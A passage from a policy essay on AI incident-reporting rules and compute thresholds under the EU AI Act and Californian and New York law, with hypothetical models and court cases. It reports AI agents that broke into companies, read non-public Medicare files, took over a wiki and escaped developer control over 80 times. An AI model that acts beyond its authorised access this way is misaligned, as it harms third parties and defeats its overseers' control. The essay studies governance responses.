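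If OpenAI did have a duty, it is also unclear when the duty began. If the fifteen days ran from when OpenAI connected the attack with its own test, they would have ended in early August. But Mission Local also reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

European law gave more support for making a report, though it was not much clearer. The duty to report serious incidents was already in force in July, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, notes that the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover and that the unit responsible had 36 staff.

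Since nobody died, the attack was a serious incident only if it did serious harm to property or broke duties that protect fundamental rights, such as the protection of personal data. When KQED reported on the attack, it was unclear whether the agents had taken customers' or partners' data. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, is clearer because it lists cyberattacks among the breaches that signatories report within five days.

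Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face hack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The definition of a general-purpose model could be one reason for the difference. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI was testing two models, one of which it had already released. If an unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act excludes models in development. The Commission could have replied that its guidelines treat all work after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. That reply is strongest if the company later releases the model, and weak if it never does. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, repeats a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and adds that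 lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies during tests, had informed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But a briefing isn't necessarily a report under the Act. OpenAI did file an incident report after thousands of its agents had taken over a German wiki between May and July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The Commission's spokesman declined to say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it came "without undue delay". The Commission said it had received no formal report from OpenAI about another incident, known as the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes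 that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

OpenAI may have been right each time, since the incidents differed. But neither a company trying to obey the Act nor an official trying to enforce it can tell from its text which of the three incidents required a formal report.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September.

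California's law was the most obvious candidate for imposing a duty, because it covers any critical safety incident involving a developer's frontier models, even if the harm happens outside California. But access to files does not count as death, injury or a billion dollars of damage, so no duty arose unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in a way that pointed to catastrophe. Applying these triggers takes little judgement. The result is predictable, but not very reassuring for the people whose files were accessed.

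Under the EU's rules, the answer depends on geography as well as severity. EU duties to protect personal data mostly don't cover Australian patients' files, so the fundamental-rights part of the definition would rarely apply. Someone would have to argue that reading the files did serious harm to property. The Code of Practice offers a better argument, if unauthorised access to a government health portal is a serious cybersecurity breach. It probably is, but the Code sets no numerical threshold for "serious". New York's law hadn't taken effect, and its trigger would have produced the same result as California's.

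When the deadline starts matters more here than in the Hugging Face case. If OpenAI knew in June what its agent had done, even the longest deadline in the table, 15 days, would have passed by the middle of July. If it found the access later, when it went back through its records, the deadline would have started then, and a September notice could have been prompt. Counting from the event would remove this doubt, but it would also punish companies for not reporting incidents they couldn't have known about.

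None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia anyway. The Californian report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which accepts it confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law and lets officials pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention sharing them with foreign governments or victims. Australia's own privacy law does require notice when someone gains unauthorised access to personal information and serious harm is likely. But that duty falls on the body that holds the information. If the files in this case contained personal information, that body was one of the parties that didn't know about the access.

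### Triggers that don't wait for harm

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more often than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found.

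The state relies on its law against unfair competition and on public nuisance, a very old and open standard for conduct that endangers the public. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so 80 losses of control could produce no reports at all. Under public nuisance, the attorney general can argue that they add up to a danger, but OpenAI can't know whether they do until a court decides.

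Legislators have tried triggers between these two. The original text of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended in March 2026, covered a model autonomously doing something no user had asked for, if this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass harm. The attack on Hugging Face would have had a good chance of qualifying. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed the earlier bill would have covered the attack too. But "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" is open to the same argument as California's fourth kind of incident.

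OpenAI has proposed a trigger that does not require estimating deaths. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports the company's suggestion that developers should monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal covers monitoring rather than reporting, and deciding what "could" have this effect takes some judgement. But a legislature could turn it into a formal trigger by requiring a report whenever a model gets past someone else's access controls and reads confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would have met that test, as would the access to the Medicare files if the portal had any working controls, and an engineer could have established this from the logs.

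This trigger would cover too many incidents. An agent that guessed a weak password and read a lunch menu would qualify if the menu were confidential. But a needless report costs much less than a missed serious incident, so it is worth collecting many needless reports. If a needless report costs $5,000 and missing a serious incident costs $5 million, reporting is worthwhile whenever the chance that the incident is serious exceeds about one in a thousand. These figures are invented, and a legislature would have to choose its own, including how much it is worth to a patient in Australia to know in June rather than September.

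## Who may set and change the number

A developer that asks why the European threshold is 10^25 FLOP rather than 2 × 10^25 may get no better answer than that legislators had to pick a number. Whether that answer is good enough depends on who picked it. If a chip maker or a think tank had announced the same figure, nobody would have any duties under it.

Legitimacy is a rule-maker's right to bind others, which is different from the quality of its rules. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds. Decisions have input legitimacy when they come from the people they bind, usually through elections, and output legitimacy when they solve those people's problems. In a 2013 article Vivien Schmidt, who studies European politics, added throughput legitimacy, which decisions have when officials make them openly and competently and listen to the people affected.

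Schmidt argues that input (citizens' say in decisions) and output (the results) can partly make up for each other. For example, people tolerate unelected central bankers as long as money keeps its value. A good procedure can't make up for a missing vote or a bad result, but a secretive or corrupt one damages trust in both input and output.

### The number in the statute

The 10^25 threshold has the best claim to input legitimacy, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in Article 51(2). But this claim is weaker because voters had very little chance to hear their representatives debate the number. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and neither the Parliament nor the Council had a compute threshold in its opening position. Small teams of negotiators added the number behind closed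 doors during the final negotiations, which ended in December 2023. Both institutions then voted on the whole Act.

California's legislature set its own threshold and kept the power to change it. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and to recommend changes to the legislature. The department has to consider how early a developer can know that the law covers it, how complicated this is to work out, and whether outsiders can check. These resemble the three practical considerations that Bommasani and colleagues had listed for choosing a threshold. If the department concludes that the threshold should be 10^27, it can only recommend this in a report, and the threshold stays the same until legislators pass a bill.

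Amending the statute is slow, but it puts no limit on what can change. A legislature could replace training compute with, say, the results of risk evaluations, since it would only be amending its own law. An executive body with delegated powers can change much less.

### What the Commission may change

Under Article 51(3), the Commission changes the European number by delegated act, a binding rule it adopts using power delegated by the legislature. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Commission to supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law and reserves the essential ones for the legislature.

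The treaty doesn't define "essential". The Court of Justice came closest to a definition in 2012, when the Parliament challenged rules on what border guards may do to ships they intercept at sea. The Court held that such rules involve political choices, because they require weighing conflicting interests, and that the legislature must make these choices. This seems to be a problem for Article 51(3), since setting any cut-off means weighing some people's losses against others'.

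The best defence of the delegation is that the legislators had already made the political choice. They decided to cover the most advanced models, and the Commission may move the threshold only when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". On this reading, the Commission could raise the threshold because leading developers now train with 10^27 FLOP, but not because companies find the duties expensive. I think this defence is correct but incomplete, because "state of the art" could mean the top 10 models or the top 50, and an official choosing between them still has to weigh burdens against risks.

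In its *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, from late 2024, the Commission says it could adjust the value or introduce additional thresholds. So it can move the cut-off and add to the proxy, but it can't change the aim, and nothing in Article 51(3) clearly allows it to abandon compute. The FAQ also keeps the threshold out of the Code of Practice, the voluntary document that nearly 1,000 stakeholders were helping to write, so developers could negotiate there how to meet their duties but not who has them.

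The procedure for a delegated act is fairly open. The Commission consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comments. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. To block the act, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720), not just of those voting. It can reject the number but not amend it. Elected politicians therefore have less say than they had in 2023, though the public would probably see more of the process.

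The Commission doesn't seem to have used this power yet. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text of the provision as of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25, though a draft in preparation would not appear there. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February put a review of the compute threshold on the year's priority list and moved the criteria for systemic risk lower on it. Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the number, but that it had not committed to doing so.

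LexisNexis also explains that where a law sets no date for a delegated act, the Commission decides when to adopt it. Article 51(3) sets no date, only the condition "when necessary". The same legislators did set a deadline in the 2026 amendments. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify by delegated act where other product laws protect people well enough to justify limiting some of the AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems.

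The missing date matters because the Parliament and the Council can object to a new threshold but have no comparable way to object when the old one stays in place. They also can't normally propose a law themselves, since that is the Commission's job in the EU. They could have changed the number when the Commission reopened the Act with its Digital Omnibus proposal, but they didn't.

### What Meta and TikTok won

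The kind of legal act officials use also matters, as a fee dispute involving two companies showed. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms pay the Commission an annual supervision fee based on each service's average monthly users in the EU. In November 2023 the Commission set the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in individual decisions. It estimated user numbers by a common method that relied on data from outside firms, and it set out the method in an annex to each decision.

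On 10 September 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled the decisions. According to the press release *Digital Services Act* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the judges considered the counting method "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act. They found nothing wrong with the companies' obligation to pay, and kept the fees in place for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, which meant until late November 2026 if nobody appealed, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Commission could adopt the method by amending its existing regulation on the fees instead of writing a new one.

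"Essential" means something different here than in the treaty. Under the treaty, the essential elements of a law are too important for the Commission to decide. The Commission could decide an essential element of the fee, but only by the more demanding procedure, under the scrutiny of the Parliament and the Council.

The ruling is awkward for the AI Act because the rules for counting compute are in guidelines, which have even less legal force than the annexes Meta and TikTok challenged. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^24 to generate private training samples that it then discards. The Act counts the generation of synthetic data but has no rule on discarded samples. The guidelines count them, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 and puts the company over a threshold it would otherwise be below. The company could argue that a counting method that determines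 its legal status is as indispensable as one that determines a fee. The Act already provides for setting such a method in a delegated act, since Article 53(5) lets the Commission use one to specify how to measure the computing resources that providers document.

The argument has a good chance of failing. The Digital Services Act expressly required the Commission to set its fee method by delegated act, whereas Article 53(5) is optional and concerns documentation. The guidelines also aren't binding, so the company can defend a different reading. But this second point becomes weaker the more closely officials follow the guidelines.

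The companies won on procedure only. *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (The Star, 2025) quotes Meta's complaint about the substance, which was that firms that make a loss pay nothing, however many users they have. The Commission could adopt the same user-counting method in a delegated act, and Meta would owe the same amount. Someone who cares only about output would say that the lawsuit achieved nothing. On Schmidt's view it achieved something, because national experts would have had a chance to comment on the method and elected politicians a chance to object to it.

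### When a committee writes the rule

Private organisations also write rules for AI. A technical standard is a specification that a standards body draws up, and it is harmonised when the body writes it at the Commission's request and it gains legal effect under EU law. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe how this works:

1. The Commission sends a request that names the legal provisions in need of support and sets target dates.
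2. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, give the work to their joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, whose working groups write the drafts.
3. An annex matches each requirement in the draft to a provision of the law, and independent consultants whom the Commission appoints check the match.
4. The national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, put the draft out for comment and then vote on it.
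5. The Commission publishes a reference to the finished text in the EU's Official Journal.

The legal effect comes from the fifth step. A company that follows a published harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. It may use another method, but then it has to justify that method in detail, so most companies have good reason to follow the committee's text.

JTC 21's work supports the duties on high-risk systems, such as the requirement of "appropriate" accuracy, and doesn't include writing a compute threshold. Numerical performance thresholds could follow, however. Bisconti and Galisai think that general AI standards should leave these to sector-specific standards, and give the example of a minimum sensitivity for software that sorts patients by urgency. A committee that sets this figure decides how many missed illnesses are acceptable.

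Most members of such committees are paid to take part. National bodies send delegations of experts, and large multinational companies can afford whole teams of them. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) say in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that small firms, academics and campaigning groups struggle to contribute at the same level, even though the Act must also regulate the large companies. JTC 21 can also adopt texts from the worldwide bodies ISO and IEC, which may further reduce the influence of weaker European participants. EU law supports organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses in standards work, but the national bodies have the votes.

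Lewis and colleagues also point out that the standards bodies' own rules forbid them to address legal compliance in the main text. Fundamental rights and ethics end up in non-binding technical reports, partly because of these rules and partly because people doubt the committees' democratic legitimacy. This restraint may be sensible, but a number in the binding text still affects people's rights even if those rights are discussed elsewhere.

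In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard written by a private body, because the standard was part of EU law. An Irish builder had used crushed rock under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building, and the builder sued the supplier. The parties disagreed about a harmonised standard for such material, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the text. The Court stressed that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the process of making such standards. This helps to explain how the system fits with an earlier ruling, *Meroni* (1958), that the institutions can't hand wide discretion to outside bodies.

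If harmonised standards are law, people should be able to read them, but the standards bodies fund themselves by selling copies. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel. The Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. ISO and IEC have since brought their own case to the General Court, and Lewis and colleagues think the outcome could decide whether standards bodies can keep funding themselves by selling copies.

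Both rulings concern finished texts. A citizen can now ask to read a harmonised standard and a judge can interpret it, but neither ruling gives anyone a vote in the committee or access to its early drafts. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, found that only one of the seven main drafts for the AI Act had been through public enquiry by early 2026. The other six were confidential working documents. To speed up the process, CEN and CENELEC decided that six of the most delayed drafts could be published directly after a positive enquiry vote, without the separate formal vote that normally follows. This removes one of the few points at which national bodies could change their minds.

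### Changing the number without surprising anyone

A threshold written into a statute becomes outdated, but if officials can change it next month, it is little help to a developer reserving chips for next year. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, treats this as a design problem and compares three ways of updating the threshold.

| Scheme | How the number changes | Main drawbacks, according to the study |
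|---|---|---|
| Dynamic threshold | Automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run | Developers find it hard to plan. Leading companies can influence it by what they disclose. It may miss gains in efficiency. |
| Regular review | Regulators reconsider it once or twice a year, after consulting industry and experts | Companies can time their projects and disclosures around the reviews. It may be too slow for sudden advances. |
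| Ongoing assessment | A standing expert body changes it whenever the evidence calls for a change | It needs a lot of expertise and close oversight. Developers may face duties they didn't expect. |

A dynamic threshold would let a company the law is supposed to regulate raise the number without anyone voting on it, though it would look the most neutral option because no official chooses the number. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 4 × 10^25. When a company announces a run of 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26, and the safety duties stop applying to every model between the old and new thresholds, perhaps including some of that company's own.

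The study tentatively prefers ongoing assessment because a permanent body can build expertise and react to breakthroughs. To make changes to the threshold less surprising, it suggests measures such as a minimum period between changes, an emergency procedure, and non-binding forecasts of future thresholds.

A threshold can change and still be predictable, provided developers know which number will apply to a model before they commit money to training it. Legislators could promise that a model keeps the threshold in force on the day its training began, or they could announce each change well in advance.

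Advance notice makes the threshold less accurate, however. If regulators give 18 months' notice and expect the compute used by the most advanced models to keep quadrupling every year, they have to announce a threshold eight times today's. If compute instead only doubles each year, it will reach about 2.8 times today's level, and the threshold will be nearly three times as high as it should be. With six months' notice, the same mistake would make it only about 40% too high. But a training run takes two to six months, and developers plan it well before it starts, so six months' notice may not be enough.

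The dilemma is also lopsided. The study treats lowering the threshold as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many older models, so most changes would be increases. An increase releases developers from duties, so few of them will complain about short notice, though a firm that has just paid for an evaluation it no longer needs might. The people who lose protection don't plan training runs and are unlikely to hear about the change. Developers' need for predictability is therefore a rather weak reason for caution about raising the number. The better reason is that the people who bear the added risk have had no say.

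### Experts and elected lawmakers

Supporters of expert bodies say that these bodies know more and act faster than legislatures. Their case on knowledge is strong, because members of parliament also have to vote on unrelated subjects such as fisheries and can hardly keep track of how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute.

In Europe, legislators have acted faster than the Commission or the standards committee. By July 2026 the Commission had been able to change the 10^25 figure for almost two years and hadn't done so, though nearly everyone outside it who commented seemed to think the figure was out of date. Legislators took a little over eight months to turn the Digital Omnibus from a proposal into law, and it changed far more than one number. The standards committee has been slower than either. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, and the bodies writing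 them aim to finish by the end of 2026. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen saying the postponement would ensure that standards and guidelines are ready first. For many high-risk systems the delay is 16 months, so people who were supposed to have legal protection from August 2026 will wait until December 2027, largely because the standards committee needed more time.

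The quickest change came through the route with the least procedure. In 2025 the Commission published final guidelines that multiplied its criterion for general-purpose models by ten, less than three months after opening a consultation. Neither the Parliament nor the Council could veto the guidelines. This suggests that speed depends less on who decides than on how many people must agree and whether anyone influential is in a hurry.

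The argument for having elected lawmakers set the threshold is that the choice partly determines who bears the risk. The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone held that independent experts can legitimately make policy that leaves people in general better off, such as rules against dangerous toys, but that decisions to take from some groups and give to others belong to politicians whom voters can remove. Setting a new threshold involves some of each. Officials who raise it because all the leading models have grown are mostly keeping an old decision up to date. If they raise it so that it covers only the top 10 models instead of the top 50, they are moving risk from developers to everyone else, and expertise in machine learning gives them no special authority to do that.

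British monetary policy shows one way to divide responsibility. Since 1997 the government has set the inflation target, and the Bank of England has set the interest rate to meet it. A minister who wants more inflation has to change the target in public. For compute, a legislature could decide how many models to cover, or what chance of danger is high enough to cover a model, along with how much notice developers should get and how far the threshold may move in one step. An expert body could then calculate the threshold on fixed dates and publish its reasons. Article 51(3) does part of this by setting a target and naming an authority, but it doesn't specify how many models count as the state of the art, when the Commission must review the threshold, or how much notice developers get.

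The comparison makes AI regulators' position look a little stronger than it is. Statisticians measure inflation by methods that most economists accept, and they don't have to ask the Bank's critics for the data. An expert body on compute would depend on developers to tell it how much they had used. It would also have to say which models are the most advanced, and ranking models by compute may not rank them by ability. GPT-5, for example, probably took less training compute than the weaker model before it. If the experts had to choose between the two rankings, they would be making a decision that the legislature thought it had already made.

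## How a classification can be challenged, and by whom

Even a threshold that the right institution sets and regularly updates will wrongly include some models and miss others, and the AI Act has a procedure for each kind of mistake. A company that thinks its model shouldn't be classified as a systemic risk can demand a reasoned decision, but someone worried about a model below the threshold has to rely on the Commission choosing to look into it.

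### A model at 1.2 × 10^25

Suppose a company plans a language model called Heron. On 1 February 2027 it works out that training will take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it has two weeks, until 15 February, to notify the Commission. Training runs at a steady pace for 100 days from 1 March, passing 10^25 FLOP on 23 May.

The company thinks Heron is too ordinary to pose a systemic risk. Article 52(2) allows it to present its arguments "with its notification", according to the text that the European Commission's *Article 52* gives as of 27 July 2026. The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to argue. The company can say that Heron lacks high-impact capabilities because it doesn't match the most advanced models. Or it can accept that Heron has those capabilities but argue that it still presents no systemic risk. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, which rules out the most obvious argument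 of this second kind.

Heron's makers choose the first. They have to include what they know about the model's capabilities, such as its scores on standard tests. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the number of parameters, the training data and methods, the tools the model will use and how much text it can take in at once. The burden of proof is on the company. Heron doesn't exist yet in February, so the company can only forecast its test scores from smaller models, which is weaker evidence than it would have later.

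According to Recital 112, reprinted in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, early notice lets the AI Office prepare for models before they reach the market, which matters most for open-source models because protective measures may be harder to apply after release.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Does the company have the systemic-risk duties? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Last day to notify the Commission and send arguments | No |
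| 23 May | Training passes 10^25 FLOP | Yes, even if the Commission is still considering the arguments |
| 1 September, if the Commission accepts | The Commission tells the company | No, from that day |
| 1 September, if the Commission rejects | The Commission confirms the classification | Yes, and they have applied since 23 May |

The company has the duties from 23 May until it hears the Commission's decision. If it wins in September, it will have paid for more than three months of unnecessary compliance for Heron. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so the wait could be longer.

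On the facts, Heron's challenge should succeed. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 had probably passed 10^26 FLOP two years earlier. Heron would use less than an eighth of that. The Commission says it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, and Heron is only 20% above it. The Commission also says that the level of "the most advanced models" rises over time.

But the same argument would work for dozens of other models. Article 52(2) is meant for exceptions, and if a hundred providers all correctly show that their models are behind the leading ones, none of those models is exceptional. The Commission could reject most of the challenges for that reason, which would keep duties on models that don't fit the definition. It could also accept them all, and decide case by case what it could settle by raising the threshold for everyone.

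### If the Commission says no

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft of its decision and let it respond. The company may see its file, except for other people's secrets, and the final decision must give reasons. These protections are close to those Waldron wants whenever officials impose a serious loss.

A provider whose challenge is rejected has no right under Article 52 to ask again. The Act lets providers request a reassessment after six months, but only for models that the Commission itself designated under Article 52(4), and Heron was classified because of its compute. This gap is strange because the company's argument will be better in a year than it was in February. Heron will fall further behind the leaders every month, and within that year the company will have real test scores instead of forecasts.

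The company can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. It has two months to do so, and the duties normally continue in the meantime unless a judge suspends them. Even after an acceptance, the company must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, for instance because it has given Heron a lot of further training, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

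### Designating a model below the line

Suppose another company trains a model called Wren with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and Wren proves unusually good at finding security holes in software. The Commission can designate Wren as a model with systemic risk under the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the data, the kinds of input and output, test results, the model's autonomy and its number of users. Most of these call for judgement, but one includes a numerical threshold. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

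The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it would have to revise its guidelines before it could designate ESM3. Wren's developer would have the extra duties from the moment the Commission informed it, and would not be liable for the time before. After six months it could request a reassessment, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons" that had arisen since the decision. The Commission has to take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again.

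The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification. The Commission doesn't have to designate the model after an alert. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* gives 23 November as the date of the next regular meeting. There is no public sign that the panel has sent an alert.

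Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but the Commission doesn't seem to have done so. The official page with the text of Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list, and in April 2026 the Commission's instructions for providers covered how to submit notifications and requests for reassessment without naming any model. There is also no official record of a designation. Unofficial websites name "systemic risk" models, but readers can't tell from an outsider's estimate of a model's compute what its provider notified or whether the Commission accepted an argument against the presumption.

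Without the list, the public can't tell whether Heron has the duties. The Commission has become more active in private. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One group of requests concerned safety and security, and the Commission hasn't named the companies that received them.

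### Where the number is final

Heron would be far below the threshold in California and New York. A developer whose model exceeded it, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, couldn't argue that the model was harmless, although it could in the EU. The threshold is conclusive, so once the count is proved, evidence of harmlessness doesn't change the legal result. The developer could still dispute the count or claim that its model wasn't general enough to be a foundation model.

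The two state laws also give no official the power to designate a model like Wren, however dangerous it is, so its developer can be certain that the frontier rules don't apply.

American courts have considered whether it is fair to refuse people the chance to prove that a rule doesn't fit them. In *Weinberger v. Salfi* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that denied benefits to most widows whose marriage had lasted less than nine months. Congress wanted to discourage people from marrying the dying to collect benefits. Mrs Salfi's husband had seemed healthy at the wedding and died of a heart attack within six months, but under the rule she could not show that the marriage was genuine. The Court accepted that individual inquiries would be expensive and intrusive, and that Congress could prefer a rule that sometimes produced the wrong result.

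Two years earlier, in *Vlandis v. Kline*, the same court had struck down a Connecticut rule that permanently classed some university students as non-residents and charged them higher fees, even if they could prove that they lived in the state. Compute thresholds look more like the marriage rule, because checking whether a model is dangerous is slow and expensive, whereas a student can prove an address with a lease and a driving licence.

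### What platform companies have argued in court

No EU court has yet ruled on the compute threshold, but the General Court has decided three cases about size thresholds for online platforms. Those cases show what might happen if Heron's makers sued.

The closest case is *ByteDance v Commission* (2024), which concerned TikTok's owner and the Digital Markets Act. The Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes certain thresholds, including a market value of €75 billion and 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company may rebut this presumption under a rule that the AI Act later repeated in almost the same words. ByteDance passed the thresholds and made three main arguments.

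| ByteDance's argument | The General Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Its market value came mainly from China, and its sales in the EU were modest, so it had no significant impact on the EU market. | Its global value, together with its many European users, showed its financial strength and its potential to earn money from those users. |
| TikTok wasn't an important gateway. ByteDance had no wider family of linked services, and TikTok's users were also on rival networks. | TikTok had grown very fast and its users, especially young ones, spent a great deal of time on it, so it was an important gateway anyway. |
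| It was a newcomer challenging Meta and Google, not an entrenched power. | That may have been true in 2018, but TikTok had since reached about half the size of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, even after its rivals copied its short videos. |

ByteDance lost and then appealed to the Court of Justice. The Court considered each argument but accepted the demanding standard of proof that the Commission had applied. General facts about a company aren't enough if they are compatible with the power that the threshold is meant to indicate. For Heron, this suggests that test scores showing a clear gap behind the leading models would help, but arguing that the company is small and European would not.

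Heron may have a slightly easier task. The Digital Markets Act refers to arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, and the Commission uses the same phrase in its AI guidelines. But Article 52 of the AI Act doesn't use the word "manifestly", so Heron could argue that the guidelines require more proof than the law does.

Rebuttals sometimes succeed. When the Commission first applied the Digital Markets Act in September 2023, it accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser weren't gateways even though they passed the thresholds. It investigated four more services, including Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, and decided in February 2024 not to designate any of them. It designated the other 22 services in that round, so about a quarter of the 29 avoided designation. In April 2024 the Commission also designated Apple's iPad operating system, which was below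 the user threshold, because business users depended on it.

In *Zalando v Commission* (2025), a German fashion retailer challenged how the Commission had counted its users. The Digital Services Act gives extra duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Zalando sells its own goods and lets other sellers use its website, and only the second activity makes it a platform under the Act. The site had more than 83 million monthly users, but Zalando estimated from the other sellers' share of its sales that only about 30 million should count. The Court ruled that because the company couldn't separate users who had seen the other sellers' goods from those who hadn't, the Commission could presume that all 83 million had. It also rejected Zalando's complaint that the counting rules were too vague to give legal certainty.

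This matters to Heron because the guidelines don't count compute used for experiments whose only result was what the engineers learned. If 3 × 10^24 of Heron's operations were of this kind, the total that counts is 9 × 10^24, which puts the model below the threshold. But if Heron's records don't separate the experiments from the training, a court that followed *Zalando* could let the Commission count all the operations.

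In *Amazon v Commission* (2025), Amazon challenged the 45-million-user threshold itself. It argued that online shops don't create systemic risks, so applying the duties to them violated its freedom to conduct a business and its right to equal treatment, among other rights. The Court agreed that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, because they cost money and restricted how it organised its operations. But it held that the interference was justified, because legislators had made no manifest error in thinking that very large marketplaces could spread illegal goods to a large part of the population.

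A company that challenged the 10^25 threshold itself would face the same lenient test. It could point out how many ordinary models have crossed the threshold since 2024, but EU courts normally judge a law by the facts when legislators adopted it. Zalando and Amazon both said they would appeal. As the rulings stand, a company has the best chance if it accepts the threshold and brings good evidence about its own case.

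### People on the other side of the line

ByteDance, Zalando and Amazon all lost, but each got a hearing and a reasoned judgment. Suppose a hospital's managers believe that criminals are using Wren to break into medical systems. Wren is below the threshold, so its developer doesn't have to assess systemic risks, and the managers want the Commission to designate it.

The channels the Commission opened in August 2026 don't fit the managers' problem. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the public complaints tool excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers. A second channel is for companies that build products on another company's model and suspect its provider of breaking those duties. Wren's developer hasn't broken the systemic-risk duties, because they don't apply to it. The third channel protects whistleblowers with a professional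 connection to a provider. An employee could use it to report that Wren's true total was above 10^25, but the managers have no inside knowledge.

People endangered by a model could write to the Commission or to members of the scientific panel, but if nobody listened, a court would probably not help. The EU's treaties let people challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them directly and individually. In *Plaumann* (1963), the Court of Justice held that a German importer of clementines didn't qualify, because anyone could start importing them. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from several countries argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak to protect them, and the Court dismissed their case because climate change affects everyone. The same reasoning would make it very hard to sue over a dangerous model, and the more people the model endangers, the harder it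 would be for any of them to show that the decision concerns them individually.

### Power that people can contest

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) offers a theory of why this should matter. It defines freedom as the absence of domination. A person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces him to respect the other's interests and opinions. This is domination even if he never interferes.

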